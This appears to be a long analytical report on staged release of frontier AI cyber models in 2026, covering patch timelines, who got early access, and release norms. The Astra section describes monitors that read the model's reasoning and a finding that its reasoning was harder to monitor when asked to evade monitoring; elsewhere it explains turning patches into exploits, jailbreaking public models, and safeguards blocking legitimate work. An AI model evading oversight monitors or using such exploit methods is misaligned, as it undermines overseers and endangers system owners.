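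Careful checking may make maintainers more willing to act. KIberblick's publisher runs a small scanning service that checks every flaw and sends a reproducible demonstration with each report. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. It averages eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports each project receives alone doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. But 15 projects is a small sample, and the publisher has an interest in its service comparing well.

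Organisations that fix their own code are much faster than open-source maintainers, who patched about three flaws a day over the summer and autumn. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, or about 100 a day. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which is generally available. Having staff and control of the code mattered more for them than having the strongest model.

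OpenAI's totals are larger. By June, users of its Codex Security tool had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the tool had automatically classed over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI did not break these down by severity, so they can't be meaningfully compared with Glasswing's.

### Patches written by the model

Models can do some of the repair work too. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each. Every one of the flaws could give an ordinary user greater control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw.

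A maintainer still has to review each patch. If each review took two hours, 948 patches would take one person about a year. Linux has many maintainers, and OpenAI says they are moving quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in one part of the kernel in the latest release. This is the best sign so far that a large project can absorb the extra work, but a project with two volunteers would struggle with a hundredth of it.

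The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Mozilla began fixing them soon after it got the reports. But they turned up only about seven months after Mozilla's large repair effort in April. Some may be in newer code, and the earlier search missed the rest. So repairs made with one model give only partial protection against attackers who later get a stronger one.

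### The head start in days

Defenders benefit if their head start is longer than the time they need to find, verify, fix and install, as the condition given earlier requires. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Finders usually wait about another 45 days before they publish the details, so that users have time to update. With those figures:

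t(fix) + t(install) = 14 + 45 = 59 days

Anthropic put the Mythos-class Fable 5 on general release 63 days after Glasswing began. Assuming attackers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, that left defenders four days to find and verify a flaw. Hardly any could have met that deadline unless they had already found the flaw on the first day.

Both figures are probably too low. Anthropic could measure patching time only for flaws that already had a patch, and most had none, so the true average must be longer. The 45 days is a convention and is weak evidence of what users do. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which the median time to patch has risen from 32 days, and half of the patches took longer than the median. Infosecurity Magazine, which published Poireault's article, reported in October that the rating agency Moody's had found that flaws attackers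 were exploiting typically took three months to patch.

Owners can also patch much faster. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days. A company such as Cloudflare can install a fix on its own servers without waiting for customers to act. The table shows how many days remain for finding and verifying a flaw under three different installation times, assuming 14 days for the patch.

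| Head start ends with | Days after 7 April | Installed in 3 days | Installed in 45 days | Installed in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 13 left | 29 short | 74 short |
| Fable 5 | 63 | 46 left | 4 left | 41 short |
| GLM-5.3 | 143 | 126 left | 84 left | 39 left |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 208–237 | 191–220 left | 149–178 left | 104–133 left |

An organisation that installs patches within days had enough time even on the shortest estimate, but one that takes 90 days had enough only if attackers had to wait for a capable open-weight model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, slightly before that range began.

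The table assumes that someone deals with the flaw straight away, but most of the flaws Anthropic finds wait in a queue. Its reviewers check about 1,000 a month. On 2 November, more than 28,000 suspected flaws had not been through outside review or gone directly to a maintainer. Checking them all at that pace would take over two years. For a flaw near the back of the queue, t(verify) alone is longer than any estimate of the head start. Anthropic checks the most serious flaws first, so those at the back should matter less if the model has rated them correctly.

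### How a patch helps attackers

The calculation leaves out attackers who find a flaw by studying its published patch. If a patch adds a check that rejects messages longer than 256 characters, anyone who compares the old and new code can see that the old version mishandles long messages. The attacker then only has to write an exploit, without searching millions of lines of code for the mistake.

Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at turning patches into exploits. Anthropic gave it flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had already patched in version 148. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests much the same skill. So since about the end of August, anyone with enough hardware has been able to turn patches into exploits.

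Open-source projects usually write their fixes in public, which makes the problem worse. A fix can be visible in a project's code before the project releases it in a new version, and users may wait longer still for their Linux distribution to package it. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at a security company, describes looking for fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from the versions people use. He calls these backport gaps, which used to be very hard to find but are now easy. Attackers may not need the patch at all. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build exploits from smaller public clues, so keeping the details quiet no longer gives projects much protection.

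A big repair effort therefore brings some danger. Each of the 629 patches protects the people who install it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw on everyone else's machines. Leaving the flaws unpatched would be no safer for long, since attackers with a similar model could find them themselves. Projects should therefore release a fix as soon as it is public, and owners should install it at once.

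### Attacks suffered and prevented

Anthropic claimed in August that early access had given defenders time to find and fix flaws. Defenders did get that time and repaired thousands of flaws, but it is much harder to show that the repairs prevented attacks. The only prevented crime in Anthropic's May report was a fraudulent $1.5 million bank transfer, which Mythos Preview helped a member bank stop. The fraud relied on a hacked email account and fake phone calls, so it is poor evidence about whether software repairs prevent attacks.

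Attacks through software flaws were already a serious problem before Glasswing. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. In Verizon's report, 31% of data breaches began with an exploited flaw. Anyone who simply compares 2026 with 2025 could therefore blame AI for a trend that had already begun, or miss an improvement that the trend obscures.

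Garrity's data for the first half of 2026 show no surge in exploitation. Attackers began exploiting about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous six months, to 495, while published flaws rose by 45%. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. However, the data cover only 12 weeks after Glasswing began, and exploitation often becomes known months later.

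By 9 November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let strangers read a website's database. The exploitation rate, below 0.5%, could be low because projects fixed the flaws in time or because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers. Garrity favors the second explanation, but he still thinks that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than attackers.

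The autumn is the more important test, because capable open-weight models were available by then. October's wave of critical vulnerability disclosures isn't evidence of more attacks, because a bigger search normally produces more disclosures. VulnCheck's November count includes about ten weeks after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, but it covers only the flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity's wider count of exploited flaws stops in June, so neither count can show whether attacks on other flaws increased in the autumn.

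To estimate what would have happened without early access, researchers could compare the organisations Anthropic admitted in April with similar ones it admitted on 2 June, over the 56 days when only the first group had the model. But Anthropic chose its first members for their importance, which also makes them attractive targets, and their customers benefited from the patches without being members. The group is also very small. If 2% of such organisations would normally suffer a serious break-in through a software flaw in 56 days, a group of 50 with no extra protection would still have a 36% chance of suffering none.

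An experiment on old software would be more practical. Researchers could give Kimi K3.1 Pro the versions of Firefox and Linux from before April and count how many it can find of the flaws that defenders have since fixed. Attackers could be using those flaws now if defenders hadn't fixed them. Running an older public model on the same code with the same budget would show how many of the flaws defenders could have found without early access. The researchers would have to make sure that neither model was trained on information about the fixes. They would also need to know how many machines had the patches installed when Kimi's weights came out.

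## Which sectors get early access and who is left out

In its first weeks, Mythos Preview went mostly to large technology companies. The 12 launch partners in Project Glasswing were ten technology companies, a bank and a software foundation. Anthropic later acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented in the first group. If cybersecurity, healthcare and infrastructure are all supposed to get new models first, this release started with only cybersecurity.

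### From 50 members to open applications

The first complaints came from people in operational technology, the controllers and software that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May that suppliers and their trade groups had been pressing for access. American Water, one of the largest regulated US water utilities, had discussed Mythos with the Office of the National Cyber Director. One source said the people who chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms". The suppliers had good reason to worry, because a government advisory in April had warned that Iran-backed hackers were disrupting US infrastructure by attacking Rockwell Automation equipment.

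On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included organisations from the five neglected sectors. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). New members had to meet security requirements before they could use the model, so some probably started well after 2 June.

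Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, the Glasswing scheme had even then reached no more than 0.1% of them.

More industrial companies joined over the summer, including Hitachi in June. *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks joined in July. On 6 October, Anthropic opened applications for its Mythos models to security teams, infrastructure operators and individuals. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, said that Glasswing members had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because the figures came from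 a survey of a limited number of members. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws were in software used by hospitals or utilities.

Two days later Anthropic started a programme specifically for infrastructure. It offers models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to 11 founding partners: four consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC), five security firms (CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi and Palo Alto Networks) and two equipment makers (Hitachi and Rockwell). None is a utility. The partners are supposed to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems, but *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reported that it was unclear how they would test fixes without interrupting service, or who would pay for the computing.

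Testing may be the harder problem. Constantin (2026) explained in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that operators often can't take industrial systems offline to patch them, so known flaws can stay open for years. A head start of a few months does little for a plant that shuts down for maintenance only once a year. Its operators would have to protect the faulty equipment another way, such as by disconnecting it from the internet. Anthropic (2026) conceded that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix".

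### The 100-million-person test

In June, Anthropic said a successful attack on the code of any of its members could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This test favours companies that supply software over organisations that use it. A regional hospital serving 300,000 people reaches less than 1/300 of the required 100 million, but a company whose patient-record software runs in a thousand hospitals might pass. Even a whole country can fall short, as Germany would with about 84 million people. An attack that cut off its entire electricity supply would not affect 100 million people unless the blackout spread to its neighbours.

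With only 200 places, that was a sensible way to choose. A supplier can fix a flaw once for all its customers, and a hospital has little code of its own to scan. But much of a hospital's risk comes from how it has set up its software. It may have a forgotten server or a contractor's account with too many permissions, and the supplier won't find either by scanning its own code.

Anthropic announced the sectors of the new members but didn't name the organisations, so outsiders can't check how it applied the test. Justin Beals, who runs the security start-up Strike Graph, approved of the controlled rollout but told SiliconANGLE that "opacity is not a security strategy". He wanted continuous, verifiable checks on the organisations with access.

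### Protecting a hospital and treating its patients

Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak offer early access to frontier models for security work, such as searching a hospital's patient portal for flaws or finding weaknesses in the software that controls a water company's pumps. Hospitals and water companies could also use frontier models to diagnose patients or run pumps, but the main restricted cyber releases of 2026, from Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Cyber, did not go first to doctors or control-room staff for those uses.

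Hospitals can use generally released models for clinical work, and they get them at the same time as everyone else. In June they may have been worse off than other customers. Hawley reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8. It probably passed on some medical questions too, so a doctor would have been less likely than a lawyer to get an answer from the new model.

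Hospitals buy healthcare products built on public models under ordinary contracts, without having to prove that their staff won't use the model for attacks. The seller typically adds privacy terms and connections to patient records.

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a medical device, and its maker may have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective for that purpose. The FDA reviews the product and its intended use, while a trusted-access programme vets the user. Joining Glasswing therefore wouldn't make Mythos an approved diagnostic tool, and a hospital with an approved tool still wouldn't be entitled to a model with fewer cyber safeguards.

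A developer could still release a clinical model in stages. It might give a diagnostic model to ten hospitals, compare the model's answers with the doctors', and widen access if the error rate was low enough. But the main purpose would be to catch the model's mistakes before they harmed more patients, rather than to get ahead of attackers.

### Restricted access in biology

The closest thing to a health-first release has been a model for laboratory research. On 16 April, nine days after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). OpenAI initially offered it only to approved business customers in the United States. It was working with customers including Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute.

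An applicant has to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and allow only approved staff to use the model, in a secure system. OpenAI opened the scheme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, 148 days after the launch. Buying a subscription doesn't automatically give access, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

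How much the excluded researchers missed is unclear. In a test by the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics on unpublished RNA sequences, the best of GPT-Rosalind's ten answers beat more than 95% of human experts at predicting what a sequence does. But the model outperformed the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on only 6 of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2, which include finding literature and designing protocols. OpenAI also gave everyone a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools and databases. A laboratory without GPT-Rosalind could therefore still do much of the same work.

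Anthropic's restrictions were more disruptive because they affected its main public model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 came out. Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reported that Fable 5 still handed off requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development.

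Anthropic promised to close that gap with trusted access for vetted scientists. Its Life Sciences Verification Program was still invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), but researchers can now apply. OpenAI has a similar scheme that offers a less restricted version of its services, but only to selected institutions that have contracts with the company, although OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

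The argument for a head start is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A security team with early access can remove a flaw before attackers find it, but a drug company can't use early access to make people immune to an engineered virus within a few months. OpenAI says that developing a new drug, from choosing a biological target to US approval, usually takes 10 to 15 years. Restricted access in biology works more like a permit, keeping a dangerous tool away from most people while letting some useful research continue. No set of repairs would let the developer safely lift the restriction.

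### Banks and governments abroad

JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported that Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were also evaluating Mythos, and that the US National Security Agency was already using it. When euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos on 4 May, no European government had access, and the White House still opposed expanding it.

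Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, wanted Europe to formally request access. Becker, reporting for Reuters, quoted Bundesbank official Theurer as saying that the European Commission and national governments should approach Anthropic, "or rather the United States". Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, disagreed, warning that giving banks broad access immediately would itself be a systemic risk because they might not be able to handle everything the model found.

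FINMA had a point, because repairs have lagged far behind the search for flaws. But that lag is a better reason to give a bank help and a gradual start than to give it nothing. European banks presumably also benefited when American companies fixed widely used products such as Windows, but they couldn't use Mythos on their own systems.

In May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, after concerns that EU banks would learn nothing about the model (Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026)). Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reported that Japan had gained access but Europe was still excluded. Spain called the EU's talks with Anthropic deadlocked, and the French bank BNP Paribas was working with Mistral on a European alternative, according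 to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

Euro zone banks were still excluded on 7 July, when the European Central Bank (ECB) gave them until 31 October to submit plans against AI-enabled attacks. Canepa, in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, reported that the ECB's chief supervisor told them to fix flaws faster, starting with systems connected to the internet. The banks had to plan for attacks using the kind of model they couldn't try themselves. Anthropic opened applications 25 days before the deadline.

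Members outside the United States also lacked access to Anthropic's newest models over the summer. Even after the government lifted the June export controls, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was open only to some vetted US organisations until October, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the new rules. Glasswing's total of more than 15 countries therefore overstates how widely these models were available.

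### Security firms with and without access

Early access can also give security companies a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June that competition between security firms used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also suits the AI companies, which can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and still charge approved customers for them.

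Three of Glasswing's launch partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. They could use Mythos Preview in their defensive work, while most of their competitors couldn't buy it. Approval itself seems to have some marketing value. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered one vendor's acceptance into Anthropic's verification programme in August, when it did not yet include the Mythos models.

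The start-up depthfirst complained that "frontier-level security has been reserved for a handful of companies". It was launching its own scheme, the *Open Defense Initiative*, so the complaint was partly an advertisement. But the company also had some evidence that those left out can still find flaws. Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg. Depthfirst said its own system had found 12 more, using older models and about $1,000 of computing, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic had reportedly spent.

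This is only one program, and depthfirst has a commercial reason to say that the software around the model matters as much as the model, because it sells that software. Still, the result fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was further ahead at writing exploits than at finding flaws. If Epoch is right, firms that sell code scanning could compete fairly well without Mythos, while penetration testers had more to lose from being left out because they have to show that an attack works.

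The October rules narrowed the gap, but a small firm whose larger rival is already approved could still lose contracts while it waits, even if it eventually gets the same access. Penetration testers need Red Team Access, and reviews for it are slow. Firms also need separate approval to serve clients, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving clients without that approval.

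### How much time latecomers got

Defenders who got access late still had a head start only if attackers could not yet get a comparable model. The table compares Anthropic's four main access dates with the planned release date of GLM-5.3 and the release date of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the two open-weight models that came closest to Mythos.

| Who got access | Date in 2026 | Days before GLM-5.3 | Days before Kimi K3.1 Pro |
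|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 organisations, mainly in technology | 7 April | 143 | 208–237 |
| About 150 more, including power, water and healthcare | 2 June | 87 | 152–181 |
| Enterprise customers scanning their own code with Claude Security | 21 August | 7 | 72–101 |
| Anyone who applied and passed the checks | 6 October | None (39 days late) | 26–55 |

Independent researchers had no general way to apply for a Mythos model until five or six weeks after anyone with enough hardware could download GLM-5.3. Even over Kimi K3.1 Pro, they had a head start of at most 55 days, slightly less than the estimated 59 days needed for patching and installation alone. The scheme therefore mainly helped the newest applicants keep up with attackers.

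OpenAI served individuals better, as it had let them apply for looser safeguards since February. A researcher excluded from Glasswing could therefore use other strong models, though perhaps not one as good at exploits.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software were a partial exception. In April, Anthropic let maintainers apply through its Claude for Open Source programme. Since October they have also been able to apply for Defense Access, but this requires a paid Claude plan, and some volunteers will be reluctant to pay to fix software they give away.

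### Help for small defenders

AI companies have also put money into helping defenders who lack staff or expensive contracts.

| Scheme | Announced in 2026 | Value | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation grants | March | $12.5 million | Money for open-source security |
| Glasswing credits | April | Up to $100 million | Use of Mythos Preview by members |
| Glasswing donations | April | $4 million | Money for open-source security groups |
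| Defender Advantage Fund | August | $35 million | Claude credits for groups that help open-source maintainers |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | September | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services |

Seven companies and divisions, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, paid for the first of these, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund supports groups that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and repairs in ways others can copy, or try to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants, so most small projects won't get one soon.

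Credits pay for computing, but the main shortage is of people to check and fix the flaws. The $4 million in donations may therefore do more good per dollar than the $35 million in credits. If an experienced maintainer costs $150,000 a year, the donations would pay for about 27 maintainers for one year. That isn't many for all the open-source software in use, but it could make a real difference to a few dozen important projects.

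OpenAI's $1 billion is by far the largest sum. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes it as a global commitment, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that US operators of essential services would come first. The United States alone has roughly 6,000 hospitals, 3,000 electric utilities and 50,000 community water systems. If OpenAI divided the money equally among them, each would get about $17,000, compared with about $2 million in credits for each of Glasswing's first members. The commitment will also probably cost OpenAI less than $1 billion if it values the subsidised access at its normal prices.

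Governments can reach some of the organisations that AI companies don't know about. In June, Anthropic began offering models and technical support to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and by October it had reached more than half the states (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). The executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, as S&P Global reported, but provided no new money for it. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, has started a programme to help its members assess and improve their security.

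Tools built on public models reach more organisations than tools built on restricted ones. Before the June expansion, Anthropic released Claude Security, which used models that were already public, and gave trusted security teams some of the software it had developed for Glasswing members. These tools suit a company that writes its own code. A rural hospital with one IT employee has almost no code to scan, and a long list of flaws would be of little use with no one to fix them. The hospital would probably gain more from the training and technical support in OpenAI's scheme than from the model itself.

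## Whether staged release has become standard practice

Hospitals, banks and software makers can plan around a head start only if AI companies keep giving them one. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so in various forms since April 2026, but two companies may follow the same policy for eight months just because it suits them both. Staged release would count as a norm if four things were true:

1. Most leading developers do it.
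2. They do it without government pressure.
3. They keep to it when a rival does not.
4. A developer that departs from it loses something, such as customers, staff or reputation.

The answer also depends on what counts as staging. A company can give defenders extra time by making the public wait for a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It can instead split the release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gives defenders extra permissions but not necessarily extra time.

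### Major releases from April to December

The table covers the strongest models of the period and the versions made for security work. "Days between" is the number of days from first access to public release or, for the Chinese models, from announcement to publication of the weights.

| Release | First users | Public release | Days between | What stayed restricted | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
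| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, 7 April | None, but Fable 5, of the same class, followed on 9 June | 63 | The whole model | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders, mid-April | None | – | The whole Cyber version | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | The public, by the end of April | By the end of April | 0 | The Cyber version, for vetted defenders from 7 May | OpenAI |
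| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable) and existing Mythos users (Mythos), 9 June | 9 June | 0 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, until the government intervened |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, 16 June | 16 June | 0 | Nothing | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 customers, 26 June | 9 July | 13 | A Cyber version, for vetted defenders from 10 August | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, 16 July | Weights by 27 July (planned) | 11 | Nothing | Moonshot |
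| GLM-5.3 | Anyone | Weights about 28 August (planned) | 14 | Nothing after the delay | Z.ai |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, 3 September | From 4 September | 1 | Advanced security work | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, October | Weights in November | Up to two months | Nothing | Moonshot |
| GPT-6 Cyber | A few approved customers, 5 November | None | – | The whole model | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public (Fable) and approved users (Mythos), 9 November | 9 November | 0 | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
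| Google's Gemini 4, Meta's Muse Wonder, xAI's latest Grok | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Each company |

Excluding the last row, three of the twelve releases went to approved users first: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra. Five were split releases, counting OpenAI's Cyber models as less restricted versions of the general models the public already had. The other four were the Chinese models, which their developers opened to everyone.

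All eight releases by Anthropic and OpenAI reserved something for approved users, and none of the four Chinese releases did. Counting a different set of releases would change the totals a little. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would add another split release, and OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind would add another restricted one. Including cheaper, weaker models would make restriction look less common, because companies usually release those to the public immediately.

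The public's wait for access has become much shorter, falling from 63 days for a Mythos-class model to 13 for GPT-5.6 and one for Astra. Writing a patch and getting it installed takes an estimated 59 days, so defenders could repair some of their systems during Mythos Preview's head start, but almost none during Astra's.

OpenAI released some of its security models to vetted defenders after the public already had the corresponding general model. Anyone could use GPT-5.6 from 9 July, 32 days before vetted defenders got GPT-5.6-Cyber. An attacker with a good jailbreak for the public model could have started a month before a penetration tester waiting for the Cyber version. Restricting access to a version with looser safeguards is still useful, because most attackers don't have a good jailbreak, but it doesn't give defenders the head start that differential access is supposed to provide.

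### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI faced a harder decision about Astra than about its earlier models because it wanted to sell Astra to everyone, but the model might reach the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's own safety policy. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out and would slow the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic's decision in April had been about releasing a model, not developing one. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

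Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI collected the evidence behind its decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into exploits, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol on this version. The drop from 100% suggests the worry was justified, although the newer flaws may also have been harder. During the test, Astra also found two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them in an attack.

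Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that let it run commands on the computer itself once the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

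Some of those safeguards were aimed at malicious users: OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, set tighter limits for accounts it considered risky, and extended its monitoring of those accounts across several conversations so that users could not hide an attack by splitting it up. Others were aimed at the model itself. Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning and actions and stop the task if Astra seems to be doing something unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task ends.

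OpenAI warned that these monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were asked to evade monitoring. This weakens a safeguard that relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, although OpenAI said Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

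At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra's full security abilities. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* reported that the group included the US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted-access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend these abilities to its Daybreak Blue tier once it was confident that the safeguards were properly calibrated. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work.

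OpenAI released the general model to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the delay partly to the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and partly to extra safety work, so the Critical finding doesn't account for all of it. The launch version could review code and write patches but refused to write an exploit to prove that a flaw was real.

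Customers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans started getting Astra a day later, before those on the $20 Plus plan. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) noted that OpenAI had used the same order for other new models. By 5 September OpenAI was opening access to Plus subscribers too, according to the Turkish report *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor* (Küstür, 2026). Some people may have waited longer, since *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* (Parvez, 2026) was still telling readers on 13 September what to do when Astra arrived.

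Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the release to that of Mythos, reporting that businesses would get Astra first so they could fix vulnerabilities. The comparison fits the advanced security abilities, which stayed restricted, but not the general model, which paying customers got a day later.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had accepted a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, which moved pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described this as a delay to the model's public release, but the passage from Amodei's essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares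 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is about pretraining.

The confusion is understandable, because Amodei announced two other delays in the same essay.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until the misuse classifiers are better | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
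| Full internal use of one frontier model | Amodei gave no figure | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

Only the pause in general release is staging in the sense used here, because delaying pretraining keeps the next model from everyone, including defenders. The pretraining delay might not affect customers for months. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic's current models would stay available. The company had put Fable 5.2 on general release three weeks earlier. Amodei wrote that the release pause had delayed some launches, but he didn't name the models in that passage, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5.2 was delayed or came out before the pause began.

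*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with the pause, which is probably the more important news for customers. Anthropic gives up sales for as long as the pause lasts, and no government appears to have ordered it. But Anthropic alone decides when the classifiers have improved enough to end the pause.

Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If the delay sets Anthropic back a full six weeks, it uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also moved more than 100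 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

### Google, Meta and xAI

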